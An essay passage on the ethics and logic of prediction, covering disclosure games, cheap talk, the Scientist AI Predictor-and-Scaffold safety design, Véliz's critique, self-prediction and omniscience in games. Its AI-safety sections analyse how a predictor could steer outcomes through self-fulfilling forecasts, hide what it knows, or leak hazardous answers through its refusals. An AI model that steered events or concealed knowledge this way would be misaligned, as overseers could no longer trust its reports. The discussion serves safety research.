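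The same limit applies to a predictor that foresees its own act. If seeing the act would make it prefer another one, and it always acts on its preferences, it can't have foreseen that act. The second condition matters because Gallow's oracle can truthfully tell a woman that she will take $1 instead of $100, if she is someone who will choose badly.

Foreknowledge of an event that nobody can prevent may still be worth sharing, because people can prepare for it. If the oracle foresees that a dam will burst on Friday, the people living below it can't stop the burst, but they can leave. A prediction that the water will cover 400 houses can still come true after everyone has heard it, but a prediction that it will drown 400 families can come true only if the families are unable or unwilling to go. The oracle should therefore look for the parts of a disaster that its hearers can't change and tell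 them about those parts.

Most warnings are conditional forecasts rather than claims of foreknowledge, and they can be both true and useful. Sayan and Çağatay note that science makes predictions of the form "If you continue to smoke this much, you will die within 10 years". A smoker who quits doesn't refute that prediction. Similarly, an engineer who says that a dam will burst usually means that it will burst unless somebody repairs it.

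A vague prophecy can also remain true after it is told. A soothsayer could truthfully tell a man that he will have a disabling accident within five years, because the man wouldn't know what to avoid. If the soothsayer added the place and date, the prophecy would be useful, but the man could then avoid the accident and make the prophecy false. He would be better off with a fallible adviser who told him that he had a 30% chance of an accident if he kept working at a particular building site.

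### What people learn from silence

If the screen goes black only for people who would prove the answer wrong, the woman who asks how she will die and sees a black screen learns that she could avoid that death. She doesn't know that trains are the danger, but she can take more care with everything.

Suppose a doctor's forecasts are bad news for 10% of patients. If she always tells people good news and always withholds bad news, every patient who hears nothing can work out that the news is bad. She can hide this only by sometimes keeping quiet about good news too. If she withholds a share w of it, the probability of bad news after silence is

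0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9w).

| Share of good news the doctor withholds | Probability of bad news after silence |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 20% | 36% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 80% | 12% |
| 100% | 10% |

If a doctor shares good news more readily than bad, her patients can infer bad news from her silence. To avoid this, she has to decide, before she knows the answers, which questions to leave unanswered. For example, if she never discusses life expectancy, a patient learns nothing about his own prognosis when she declines to discuss it.

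Competition can force people to reveal bad news. Suppose ten people are selling cars, and a trusted mechanic has given each a certificate forecasting how long the car will run. The forecasts are one year, two years and so on up to ten. Sellers can show or hide their certificates but can't forge them, and buyers pay more for cars they expect to last longer.

1. If everyone hid their certificates, buyers would expect 5.5 years from each car. Sellers with six years or more would gain by showing theirs.
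2. The hidden forecasts would then average three years, so the sellers with four and five years would show theirs.
3. The average would fall to two years, so the seller with three years would show his.
4. It would fall to 1.5 years, so the seller with two years would show hers.

Only the one-year certificate stays hidden, so everyone can guess what it is. Economists call this *unravelling*. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981.

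The argument depends on strong assumptions. Showing a certificate has to cost nothing, and buyers have to know that every seller has one. If some cars had never been to the mechanic, a seller with a bad forecast could pretend that hers was one of them. Buyers also have to be suspicious enough of sellers who stay silent. In laboratory experiments that Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin published in 2021, people underestimated how bad the hidden news was, so players with bad news could gain by hiding it.

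A predictor can't rely on silence to keep a secret, or on people to interpret that silence correctly. If a health ministry publishes every reassuring forecast, some people will take a day without one as bad news and panic, while others won't notice.

### What a biased predictor can credibly say

The sellers' certificates are credible because nobody can forge them, but most predictors can't prove what they foresee when they announce it. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much such a predictor can tell someone whose interests differ slightly from its own.

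Suppose a forecaster knows how severe a flood will be on a scale from 0 to 1, and the mayor knows only that every value is equally likely. The mayor wants her level of preparation to equal the severity, but the forecaster wants it to be 0.1 higher. Each person's loss is the square of the difference between her actual level of preparation and the level that person wants.

If the mayor believed exact figures, the forecaster would report a flood of 0.5 as 0.6. Knowing this, she would subtract 0.1, so he would report 0.7 instead. She therefore can't trust an exact figure, but she can believe him if he only says "mild" when the severity is below 0.3 and "severe" when it is above. She then prepares at the average for that range, which is 0.15 or 0.65. When the severity is exactly 0.3, he would like her to prepare at 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both responses, so either message suits him equally.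 He does better by saying "mild" for anything milder and "severe" for anything worse.

If b is the size of the bias, N messages can work only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1.

With a bias of 0.1, the left side is 0.4 for two messages and 1.2 for three, so two is the limit. A bias of 0.01 would allow up to seven messages. With a bias of 0.25 or more, the mayor would learn nothing from what the forecaster said.

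The forecaster's bias hurts him too. His average loss is about 0.041 with two messages, but it would be 0.01 if he always reported the exact severity and the mayor believed him. He would gain by giving up the ability to exaggerate, for example by letting an auditor see his calculations.

The mayor has to discount what he tells her even if his bias is unselfish. He may, for example, want her to prepare more because he thinks mayors are careless with other people's lives. A predictor that skews its forecasts for people's own good is therefore less able to help them.

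### A predictor with no stake in the answer

One remedy is to build a predictor that has no stake in how people respond. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out requirements for such a system, called Scientist AI. A separate program decides whether to release the predictor's answers.

The central part, the Predictor, takes a statement in ordinary language and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, someone enters the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the Predictor returns 5%.

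Developers train the Predictor on records that separate facts from claims. A measurement counts as a fact, but a sentence from the Flat Earth Society's website counts only as evidence that the society published it, and the Predictor has to estimate separately whether the sentence is true. This training is meant to stop the Predictor from imitating the people whose words it learns from, including their goals and deceptions.

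The Predictor is trained to match the *Bayesian posterior*, the set of probabilities that follows from a broad starting assumption about the world and a fixed collection of data. It gets a perfect training score only if all its answers match those probabilities.

Training must also be *consequence-invariant*, meaning that it never favours a version of the Predictor because of what its answers would cause. LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer playing for Brazil in the World Cup who wants to predict the result. He can forecast that Brazil will lose, then play badly to make the forecast come true. The requirement rules out rewarding a model for live forecasts that people act on, which was how the ticket site learned to exaggerate. It also forbids developers from comparing several versions after release and keeping the one whose forecasts turned out best. A company might find it hard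 to give up this kind of comparison, because it is the most natural way to choose a product.

Developers may record what happened after a forecast and add it to the data for a later training run. The Predictor can also answer questions about the effects of its own announcements. But causing those effects never improves its training score.

Bengio and colleagues' formal version of the requirement is that swapping future outcomes the starting assumption treats as equally likely must not change the training score. If it does, the training favours some outcomes over others. In one of their examples, a marker moves one step left or right along a line each turn, and if the predictor announces a chance of moving right between 25% and 75%, that becomes the actual chance. A predictor could use its announcements to push the marker towards +5 from both sides. One that treats left and right symmetrically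 can't do this, because its push at −3 must be equal and opposite to its push at +3. The requirement therefore rules out many kinds of steering, but the predictor could still steer the marker towards 0, since that strategy is the same in both directions.

### The decision to release

The program that decides what people see is the *Scaffold*. For each question, it would work roughly as follows:

1. It looks for a fixed point, using the Predictor to estimate the effect of each possible announcement.
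2. If there are several, it chooses among them by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest predicted harm. If there are none, it can take the figure with the smallest gap between the announcement and the resulting probability.
3. It asks the Predictor how likely some harm H would be if it released the figure, and how likely H would be if it gave no answer. The designers decide in advance what counts as H.
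4. If releasing the figure would raise the log-odds of H by at least a threshold α, it returns "noprediction" instead.

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). If R is the probability of harm after release and A the probability after abstaining, the Scaffold withholds the answer when

ln(R/(1 − R)) − ln(A/(1 − A)) ≥ α.

Suppose H is a bank run, which has a 70% chance if nobody publishes a forecast, and α is 1. Announcing 90% would raise the log-odds from 0.85 to 2.20, an increase of 1.35, so the Scaffold would withhold it. Announcing 10% would lower the log-odds, so the Scaffold would allow it. If the designers had instead told the Scaffold in step 2 to pick the stable figure closest to the probability without a forecast, it would have chosen 90% and then withheld it. The depositors would then face a 70% chance of a run, even though announcing 10% would have been both accurate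 and safer.

Using log-odds makes the rule stricter about rare harms than common ones. Suppose α is 0.5. An answer that raises the chance of harm from one in a million to two in a million increases the log-odds by 0.69, so the Scaffold withholds it. An answer that raises the chance from 50% to 60% increases them by only 0.41, so the Scaffold gives it. This may be sensible if H is a catastrophe that is normally almost impossible, but less so for bank runs. Bengio and colleagues also treat every probability below some small floor as equal to that floor. With a floor of one in 1,000, the Scaffold would ignore the rise from one to two in a million.

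In LawZero's example, someone asks whether a series of steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55% and estimates that releasing this answer has a 30% chance of causing harm, so the Scaffold returns "noprediction". If the chance of harm would otherwise be 1%, releasing the answer would raise the log-odds of harm by 3.75.

However, a refusal also reveals information. If the Scaffold answers questions about recipes that fail and refuses questions about recipes that work, a poisoner can find a working recipe by asking about many and noting which questions it refuses. The comparison in step 3 could make this worse. Suppose he learns so much from a refusal that the chance of harm after silence is 28%. Releasing the answer then adds only about 0.10 to the log-odds. With α at 0.5, the Scaffold would release the answer because he could already infer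 most of it from the refusal.

Bengio and colleagues' limit on the whole system's risk would cover this leak, because it compares the system with one that never answers questions and so reveals nothing by staying silent. To meet the limit, designers might have to make the Scaffold refuse every question about making toxins, including those about recipes that fail.

The limit on total risk is also necessary because small risks can add up. If 50 answers each raise the log-odds of harm by just under 0.1 and their effects accumulate, the chance of harm could rise from 1% to about 60%, even though the Scaffold approved every answer. Bengio and colleagues accept that designers must check or assume that this doesn't happen.

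The rule also treats silence as the cautious choice, which it often isn't. If an official asks whether a dam is likely to burst, a warning would lower the chance of deaths, so the Scaffold would release it. But the rule only covers whether to release answers to questions, so it doesn't require the system to warn people about a dam that nobody has asked about.

The design is attractive partly because the Scaffold can withhold a figure but has no reason to distort it. Crawford and Sobel's mayor had to discount everything the forecaster said, whereas a user who trusted the Predictor would have to interpret only the refusals and the choice among fixed points.

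### What the safety theorem proves

A Predictor might still turn out dangerous by accident, for instance by underestimating harm so consistently that the Scaffold keeps approving answers it should withhold. Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on the probability of this:

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R.

Untrained, randomly initialised Predictors are sorted into bands with similar training scores. R is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous fraction within a band. If R is at most one in a billion and C is at most 1,000, the probability of ending up with a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

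The proof is short, and its conclusion depends almost entirely on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would usually require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a mental-health chatbot could seriously harm 100 healthy users only if the Predictor wrongly approved about 100 of its replies to each user. If the mistakes were independent and each had a 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 happening would be 10^(−20,000). They argue that C is small because consequence-invariant training gives the Predictor no incentive to coordinate its mistakes.

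Bengio and colleagues present the tiny number as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume that the mistakes are independent. This is wise, because the mistakes might have a common cause. A Predictor that never learned to recognise slow emotional manipulation could make all 10,000. They acknowledge that their estimate would weaken if dangerous errors lay in directions that training hardly penalises. They suggest searching for dangerous Predictors with similar training scores. Such a search could show that R is too large but couldn't prove that it is small.

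The argument is also weaker for harms that require only one mistake rather than many. A single wrongly released answer about a toxin might be enough, and safety would then depend on whether the Predictor judged that one case correctly.

Bengio and colleagues measure danger by what the ideal posterior would predict from the available data, so the Predictor could miss a hazard that the data don't reveal, and the theorem might not cover it. The theorem also doesn't cover honest mistakes due to too little data or computing power, people who misuse an honest Predictor, or several Predictors that influence one another. The paper gives no finished method for sorting facts from claims. The requirement for audited criteria leaves open who should audit them and whether the public should see the fixed points that the Scaffold rejected.

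A clever enough Predictor might hide what it knows. To discourage this, the design requires it to explain its answers using statements whose probabilities it must also estimate. A false explanation should then cause inconsistencies that training penalises. Bengio and colleagues accept that this only partly solves the problem, because some of what the Predictor has learned might never appear in words.

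Another objection is that the system still has goals even if the Predictor has none. LawZero writes that the training produces "neither sycophant nor schemer, but it does not thereby produce a saint". Somebody still has to name the harm, set the threshold and rank the fixed points. Doing this in readable code is better than leaving it to motives that nobody can inspect, but it gives great power to the people who write the code.

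### Predictions as a form of power

The philosopher Carissa Véliz centres her book *Prophecy* (2026) on that power. El Español's *¿Es la IA el nuevo oráculo de Delfos?* (2026) reports her view that every prediction is a guess, contains wishes, involves relations of power, runs into limits that nobody can overcome, and can do harm. In The Maybe's *Beware the AI Prophets*, she describes a prediction as a command disguised as a description. For example, an executive who says that AI will do your job next year may persuade your employer to buy the software that replaces you.

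Her case is most convincing when a forecast goes to someone other than the person it describes. LiFO's *Τa chatbot δεν λένε την αλήθεια. Απλώς τη μαντεύουν* gives her example of a job applicant whom a computer system scores as unemployable. If many companies use similar systems, she may never find work, and the score will look correct. If 20 companies judged her independently and each had a 10% chance of making her an offer, she would have an 88% chance of at least one. If they all relied on one score that she had a 10% chance of passing, her chance of any offer would be at most 10%.

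Telling the applicant her score wouldn't help much, because the companies would still act on it. The main question is whether the companies should have the score at all. According to Ethics Unwrapped, Véliz also argues that companies and governments would be less interested in watching people if they weren't trying to predict people's lives. On this view, even an unannounced forecast can do harm, because someone had to collect the data for it.

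Véliz's broader claim that predictions are mainly instruments of power is too strong. When a patient asks how long she is likely to live and her doctor tells her, the forecast gives her more control over her life. Véliz doesn't deny that statistics are useful, and even a sympathetic review, also titled *Prophecy*, calls prediction indispensable for things like weather and epidemics. The Philosopher's *Prediction, Power, and the Fight for the Future* (2026) is less sympathetic and says the path she draws from ancient oracles to computer scientists is simplistic.

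*The Future Doesn't Get Predicted — It Gets Produced* (Véliz, 2026) recommends asking who is making a prediction, what evidence supports it and who gains if people believe it. Véliz applies these questions to claims that AI has more than a 10% chance of destroying humanity by 2030. They are good questions. The flood example shows why a speaker's interests matter, but also that a biased forecaster can still tell people something true and important. A financial motive is a reason to examine the evidence more closely, but it doesn't show that the prediction is false.

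If predictions are exercises of power, so are rules about which predictions people may hear, including the Scaffold's rule. According to the review, the emperor Augustus used astrology to support his own rise, then in 11 CE banned private consultations with astrologers and any question about anyone's death. Because he banned the questions and not just the unwelcome answers, people could not infer from an astrologer's refusal whether Augustus would die soon. The ban was an effective way to keep a secret, and it served Augustus.

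### Withholding a forecast for someone's own good

Refusing to help a poisoner protects other people, but a doctor who hides a prognosis to spare a patient's feelings is being paternalistic, either overriding the patient's wishes or never asking about them.

The main objection is that the patient loses the chance to prepare, which may be the only benefit of bad news about an unavoidable event. She knows better than the doctor whether she wants to travel, work or make peace with her brother. The practice also frightens people who are well. In the earlier example, where the doctor hides all the bad news and 20% of the good news, 64% of the patients who hear nothing are well.

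The best argument for silence is that a forecast can cause the harm it describes. A student who hears that he will probably fail an exam may stop studying. His teacher can keep quiet without thinking him too weak to hear the truth, because telling him would make him more likely to fail. But she usually has a better option than silence, such as telling him that students who work through the old exam papers tend to pass.

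Before predicting an event that nothing can prevent, an agent can ask people what they want to know. Genetic clinics do this with Huntington's disease, an incurable brain disease that each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting. A test can show whether someone has inherited the disease, but most people at risk choose not to be tested. Counsellors discuss the decision with them before the test, when nobody knows the result, so someone who declines can't infer anything about her result from not being told.

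Letting each person decide whether to hear a prediction respects both those who want to know and those who don't, but it works only if one person can hear it without affecting anyone else. If one identical twin takes a genetic test, her result also applies to her sister. Depositors who hear a forecast of a bank run may withdraw their money and cause the bank to fail, which harms the other depositors.

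## Predictors that foresee their own choices or their opponents'

The analyst at the road authority has until Friday evening to decide whether to broadcast her figure. Her broadcast would also be an event, so a predictor good enough to foresee Saturday's traffic might foresee the broadcast too. If she were that predictor, she might know on Thursday what she would decide on Friday, and it isn't obvious that she would still have a decision to make.

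### Whether deliberation leaves room for prediction

The philosopher Isaac Levi held that "deliberation crowds out prediction". On his view, which Wolfgang Spohn shares, a person who is still choosing between two acts can't assign a probability to either. So while the analyst is deciding whether to broadcast, she can't be certain that she will, or even think it 60% likely.

In their best-known argument, Levi and Spohn treat a person's probability for an event as the rate at which she would bet on it. Suppose the analyst slightly prefers to stay silent, and broadcasting would be as bad for her as losing $5. A colleague offers her a ticket that pays $20 if she broadcasts. She can collect the prize by broadcasting, so the ticket is worth up to $15 to her, or 75% of the prize. A ticket with a $200 prize would be worth up to $195, or 97.5% of the prize, and one with a $4 prize would be worth nothing.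 Her betting rate depends on the prize and not on how likely she is to broadcast, so Levi and Spohn conclude that she has no probability for the act.

Włodek Rabinowicz and Alan Hájek both reject the conclusion that an agent can't assign probabilities to her own choices while deliberating. A bet on her own choice changes that choice, which makes it a bad way to measure the probability she assigns, but this doesn't show that she assigns none. If two colleagues bet on her decision without telling her, their odds make sense, and she could privately agree with them.

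Banning these probabilities would also rule out many others. The chance of a jam is 80% if she says nothing and 60% if she announces 60%. If she may not ask how likely she is to speak, she can say only that the chance of a jam on Saturday is 60% or 80%. She would have the same trouble with anything else that depended on her decision, such as whether to book the studio.

Levi's side can say that these probabilities don't help an agent choose. James Joyce largely agrees, but doesn't think this is a reason to ban them. In a passage that *Does deliberation limit prediction?* quotes, he argues that they "wash out" when an agent calculates the value of each option, because the value of broadcasting depends on what would happen if she broadcast, not on how likely she is to do it. This is true of most choices, but Death in Damascus seems to be an exception, because on the causal theory the value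 of each city depends on how likely the traveller thinks she is to go there.

Amanda Askell's claim is weaker than Levi's. She allows that people can often, but not always, predict the choices they are deliberating about. Suppose Bob, who does the opposite of whatever anyone predicts, is also his own prediction machine. He may be unable to rebel. If he intends to raise his left hand, notices this and switches to the right, he may notice the new intention as well. If he can't help forming an accurate prediction between his last change of mind and his act, that prediction comes true however rebellious he is.

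### Predictions that an agent makes true by acting

In *Epistemic Freedom* (1989), J. David Velleman argues that a person can often predict her next act in several incompatible ways, each of which would be correct because she would act accordingly. If the analyst concludes "I'm going to broadcast", she will broadcast, but she would keep quiet if she concluded that she was going to do that instead. On Velleman's view, making up her mind amounts to choosing one of these self-fulfilling predictions.

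Ordinary forecasters have to follow the evidence, but the analyst can predict that she will broadcast before she has evidence for it, because her prediction will supply the evidence. A colleague watching her can't do the same, because he may have good reason to think she'll keep quiet, and believing otherwise wouldn't make her broadcast. Velleman thinks this difference explains why a person's own future seems open to her, even if earlier events have already determined what she will do.

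The view fits simple acts in the near future best. A smoker who predicts that he will never smoke again may be sincere and still smoke within days. The view also doesn't explain how the analyst should choose between two predictions when either would come true if she made it. She can't choose by accuracy, so she has to ask which act is better, which is ordinary deliberation.

### Certainty from another source

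Velleman's analyst knows what she will do because she has decided. She would be in a different position if she had learned it from a brain scan or a crystal ball. Baker, in *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect*, calls the first kind of knowledge deliberative and the second non-deliberative, and argues that only the second rules out deliberation. His argument has three premises:

- If an agent is non-deliberatively certain that she will do something, she can't rationally deliberate about whether to do it.
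- A perfectly rational agent must be able to deliberate about something.
- An omniscient agent is non-deliberatively certain about everything she will do.

It follows that no agent can be both omniscient and perfectly rational. The first premise requires certainty because an agent who is less than certain can still deliberate. A writer may know that he never finishes a paper without a deadline and still deliberate about whether to finish this one, since he might have more resolve this time.

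The philosopher David Hunt objects that the first premise makes a perfectly rational agent reason like a fatalist, even though believing that she will do something doesn't commit her to believing it is inevitable. Baker answers that an omniscient and perfectly rational agent would be right to reason this way. Suppose the analyst is such an agent and will stay silent.

1. She is certain that she will stay silent, and that she will do so by deciding to.
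2. She can't drop these certainties by choosing to. People can't change their beliefs at will, and her evidence leaves her nothing to doubt.
3. While she has them, she can't decide to broadcast, because a perfectly rational agent doesn't decide to do what she is certain she won't do.
4. She could then broadcast only by some accident, and no such accident occurs, since she does stay silent.
5. So from the moment she became certain, staying silent was the only thing in her power.

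This avoids the mistake in the quick fatalist argument, which treated an event as necessary merely because somebody knew about it. Here the necessity comes from the analyst's state of mind and begins only once she is certain. The third step is the easiest to question, because "she can't rationally do it" usually doesn't mean "she can't do it". Baker replies that people decide against their own certainties only through faults such as panic or wishful thinking, and that a perfectly rational agent has no such faults.

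The argument therefore doesn't apply to anyone who can doubt her source. Gallow's chooser could conclude that the oracle was wrong about her taking the $1, and an analyst with a 99% reliable forecast of her own decision can also conclude that the forecast is wrong.

Rabinowicz suggests that an agent could *bracket* what she knows about her own act, setting it aside while she thinks. Baker compares this to a teacher who ignores what he knows about his students' taste in music when he marks their papers. It's sensible for him to ignore facts that are irrelevant or would bias him. But Baker is mainly arguing against philosophers who define what a person has reason to do as whatever a perfectly informed and rational version of her would do or advise. They can't let the ideal version ignore irrelevant facts, because they rely on it to determine which facts are relevant. The analyst can bracket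 her prediction without circularity, because she isn't trying to define reasons and already knows that the depositors or drivers matter and that her own predicted decision doesn't.

Baker also considers an agent who plans everything she will do while she is still ignorant, and becomes omniscient afterwards. This agent has really deliberated, but without the knowledge she later gained. She also cannot use her omniscience to improve her plans, because she now knows that she will carry them out.

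### A program that knows its own choice

Programmers face a version of this difficulty when they try to specify how a program should choose. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems for agents that are part of the world they reason about, illustrates it with a program that can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and is designed to get as much money as possible.

One natural way for the program to choose is to compare how much money it expects given each choice. To calculate this for the $5 bill, it divides by the probability that it takes the $5 bill. If it already knows that it will take the $10, that probability is zero, so the result is undefined.

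A program that relies on logical proofs can fail more badly. Suppose it searches for a proof that taking the $5 leads to more money than taking the $10. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Consider the statement "If I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0." If the program found a proof of this statement, it would take the $5, which would make the first half true. The second half would also be true, because the program wouldn't take the $10, and logicians count an "if" statement as true whenever its first part is false. So a proof of the statement would make the statement true. A theorem of the logician Martin Löb implies that if one can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the statement is provable. If the program searches for long enough, it finds the proof and takes the $5.

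The program never discovers its mistake, because it never takes the $10. The hospital that withheld extra care had the same problem when a predictor exaggerated the danger of that care.

Making the program slightly unsure of its choice may not help. Suppose a robot almost always turns left and believes it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It will keep turning left because it expects a damaged robot to do everything badly, including turning right. *Embedded Agency* suggests trying each action at random now and then, as the hospital could, but this would be reckless for a predictor deciding whether to announce a bank run.

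### Whether foreknowledge comes too late to use

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foreknowledge and Free Will* sets out the best-known dispute about foreknowledge in philosophy of religion, which is whether people can be free if God already knows what they will do. A separate dispute is whether knowing the future would help God make his own choices.

The dispute is about *simple foreknowledge*, in which God knows what will happen because it will happen, but doesn't know what free people would have done in circumstances that never arise. In *God, Time, and Knowledge* (1989), William Hasker argues that God can't use such knowledge to guide anything he does, because the future he sees already includes his own actions and all their effects. Suppose he sees a village starving in August and wonders whether to send rain in May. The famine he sees is the one that follows whatever he does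 in May. If he used his knowledge of August to decide about May, the decision and the famine would each depend on the other.

Hasker, an open theist, argues that a God with simple foreknowledge could not use it to run the world any better. He means this to reassure believers that they give up very little by accepting open theism.

Hunt replies that the circle appears only when God's act helps to bring about the event he foresees. God could avoid it in a game of rock, paper, scissors, where both players show their hands at the same moment, so neither can influence the other's choice. If God foresees that his opponent will show rock, he can show paper and win. His opponent's choice then explains his own without being explained by it.

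Hasker could answer that God also foresees himself showing paper and so has nothing left to decide, but this is a different objection, much closer to Baker's. Even if God has always known both moves, he can still show paper *because* his opponent shows rock. Dean Zimmerman also defends some use for simple foreknowledge in a 2012 essay. Replies of this type depend on the order in which events and decisions explain each other, which can differ from the order in which they happen or in which God learns of them.

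Hunt seems right about the principle, but it may apply to few cases. When God intervenes on Monday, he changes who meets whom on Tuesday, and after a few years his intervention may have affected almost every human event. He could safely use knowledge of an eclipse a thousand years away, or of a stranger's move in the next second, but he couldn't use knowledge of next year's harvest to decide whether to water this year's fields.

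### Societies of agents with foreknowledge

Agents in an ordinary computer simulation can't have foreknowledge, because the program works out Monday before Tuesday, so on Monday there are no Tuesday events to know about. *Agents with Exact Foreknowledge* (Doran, 2003) avoids this by generating a whole history as the solution to a *constraint satisfaction problem*, a puzzle like sudoku in which every blank must be filled without breaking any rules. The blanks can include what happens each day and what every agent does. Some rules cover how the world works and how agents choose. To give an agent foreknowledge, one adds the rule that whatever she foresees must match what later happens, though she may not foresee everything.

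For example, suppose a traveller will cross a river on Tuesday unless she foresees dying there, and anyone who crosses during a flood dies. If the river floods and she crosses, she must have foreseen her death, so she wouldn't have crossed. If it floods and she stays at home, she foresaw no death there, so she would have crossed. No history with a flood satisfies all the rules, so the computer can return only histories in which the river doesn't flood.

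The search has rejected every history that contains a flood, so someone reading the remaining histories might wrongly conclude that the traveller's foresight controls the weather. Floods become possible again if her foresight doesn't extend to Tuesday, or if she is too stubborn or forgetful to act on it. When several histories satisfy the rules, the order of the search may determine which one the agents live through, which gives the programmer some of the power that the newspaper editor had over the bank.

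Doran used such societies to study when foreknowledge benefits rational agents and when it harms them, and implemented the special case of agents who foresee their own deaths. That knowledge could help or harm. A miller who knows she will die in March can spend February teaching her neighbour to run the mill. But a farmer who knows he will die in March has no selfish reason to sow wheat that ripens in July, and if he stops working, his village may go hungry. The overall effect depends on how much of people's work benefits others after their death, and on how much they care about that. A simulation can show which histories are consistent with a given set of rules, but the programmer has to choose how people respond to knowing when they'll die.

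### Why foresight loses at Chicken

Knowing an opponent's move wins every game of rock, paper, scissors, but it can be a handicap in other games. In Chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Each driver ranks the four possible results from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). In the table, the opponent's rank comes first and the predictor's second.

| | Predictor swerves | Predictor goes straight |
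|---|---|---|
| Opponent swerves | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Opponent goes straight | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the predictor always foresees the opponent's move, and she knows this. If she swerves, it will go straight, and she will get 2. If she goes straight, it will swerve, because it prefers 2 to 1, and she will get 4. She therefore goes straight, and the predictor has to yield. Steven Brams, in *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves* (1983), calls this the paradox of omniscience. He counts 78 different games in which two players each have two options and rank the outcomes without ties. The paradox occurs in six of them.

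The predictor loses because it foresees her move and she knows that it does. Brams notes that both conditions are necessary. If she were going straight anyway, foreseeing this would save the predictor's life. But when she knows it will foresee her move, she in effect moves first and it moves second. Athenarium's *The Game of Chicken* makes the same point about human players, reporting the economist Thomas Schelling's view that a driver wins by committing first and leaving the other driver the last chance to avoid a crash. A predictor that can't help foreseeing its opponent's move always has that last chance.

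Gizmodo's *Why an omniscient foe will always lose a game of chicken* retells the story with space shuttles and an all-knowing alien, and points out that the alien can still die. An alien that didn't mind crashing would have no reason to yield, and a human who challenged it would die.

The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. Brams and Kilgour (2017), in *Stabilizing Unstable Outcomes in Prediction Games*, give a method for an opponent who knows that the predictor is right with probability p and will act on its forecast. If one treats the ranks as amounts, the method gives these values for her choices in Chicken:

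value of going straight = 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p

value of swerving = 2p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − p.

Going straight is better whenever p is above 1/2, so any predictor that beats a coin toss has to yield.

But ranks don't show how much worse a crash is than a loss of face. If a crash is worth −100 instead of 1, going straight is better for her than swerving only if p is above 103/105, or about 98.1%. Against a predictor that is right 90% of the time, going straight is worth −6.4 to her on average and swerving is worth 2.1, so she swerves. The predictor usually foresees this and goes straight, so it gets 3.9 on average. A perfect predictor would get 2. When a crash would be terrible, it's therefore much better to be known as a good predictor than as a perfect one.

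Brams proposes to resolve the paradox by changing the rules so that players can take turns switching their moves after their first choices. An opponent who goes straight then has to consider what the predictor may do next, and far-sighted players can settle on the result where both swerve. Jeff Jordan (2023), in *Game theory and omniscience*, argues that this does not resolve the paradox in normal games, where each player chooses once. He seems right, because the new rules describe a different game. They can fit a dispute between governments, which often have weeks to reconsider, but not two drivers a hundred metres apart, who have no time to change their moves.

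### When foresight helps both sides

Brams and Kilgour also identify eight games in which the predictor gains when its opponent knows about its foresight. The rankings in one of these games fit a factory that can follow the safety rules or cut corners and an inspector who can trust the factory or inspect it. The factory's rank comes first.

| | Inspector trusts | Inspector inspects |
|---|---|---|
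| Factory follows the rules | 3, 4 | 2, 2 |
| Factory cuts corners | 4, 1 | 1, 3 |

Without foresight, no pair of choices is stable. If the inspector trusts the factory, it cuts corners. If it cuts corners, she inspects. If she inspects, it follows the rules, and then she would rather trust it and save herself the trip. But if she always foresees what the factory will do, and its manager knows this, he expects to be trusted if he follows the rules, which is worth 3 to him, and caught if he cuts corners, which is worth 1. So he follows the rules, and she gets her best result. If the ranks are treated as amounts, following the rules is still his better choice whenever she is right more than half the time.

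In both games, the opponent knows that the predictor will choose its best response. In Chicken, the predictor's best response to aggression is to give in, which rewards the aggressor, whereas the inspector's best response to cheating punishes the cheat. A player should therefore want others to know about its foresight if and only if it would gain by letting them move first.

Brams and Kilgour use games from their list to model the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and the dispute between Israel and Iran over nuclear weapons in 2015. They think one side's prediction of the other helped to produce a settlement in each case. They may be right, but the two examples are weak evidence because Brams and Kilgour chose the rankings of outcomes after they knew how the disputes turned out.

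### Agents that can simulate their predictor

In 2010, the AI researcher Gary Drescher described a related problem, usually called *agent simulates predictor*. It is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the chooser is a program with a great deal of computing power. The predictor relies on a general understanding of how the chooser makes decisions and how much the chooser can calculate, without running the chooser's program. The chooser, however, can run the predictor's program from start to finish.

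The chooser runs the predictor and learns what it has put in Box B. Nothing the chooser does will change the contents, so it takes both boxes. The predictor can work out in general terms that a chooser this powerful would do that, so it has left Box B empty, and the chooser gets only $1,000. A slower program that reasons in the same way but can't run the predictor may take only Box B and find $1 million in it.

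Drescher's problem resembles Chicken with the roles reversed. In Chicken, the predictor does worse because its opponent can count on its response. Here the chooser does worse, because the predictor can count on it to look ahead and take both boxes. Running the predictor's program shows the chooser what is in Box B, just as a transparent box would.

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* discusses a formal version in which the chooser acts on what it can prove. It can prove that taking only Box B would leave it with nothing, but not that doing so would earn it $1 million. The chooser can't prove that the predictor's logic is consistent, so one could argue that taking both boxes is the right choice for it. The result is still worrying, because the chooser undervalues an option it never takes, as the program with the $5 bill did.

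### Commitment, ignorance and concealment

An agent whose foresight is a handicap can try to commit itself in advance, avoid looking, or hide the fact that it can look.

A commitment works if the opponent learns about it before she commits herself and knows that the agent can't back out. If the predictor in Chicken visibly locks its steering wheel, her best response is to swerve. The predictor has to lock the wheel before it predicts her choice. If it first checks whether she will go straight, and locks the wheel only if she won't, she can still win by deciding to go straight. Commitment is also the most dangerous remedy, because two drivers who lock their wheels at the same time will crash. The chooser in Drescher's problem doesn't face this risk. If it can bind itself to take only Box B, and the predictor's general understanding covers this, Box B will be full.

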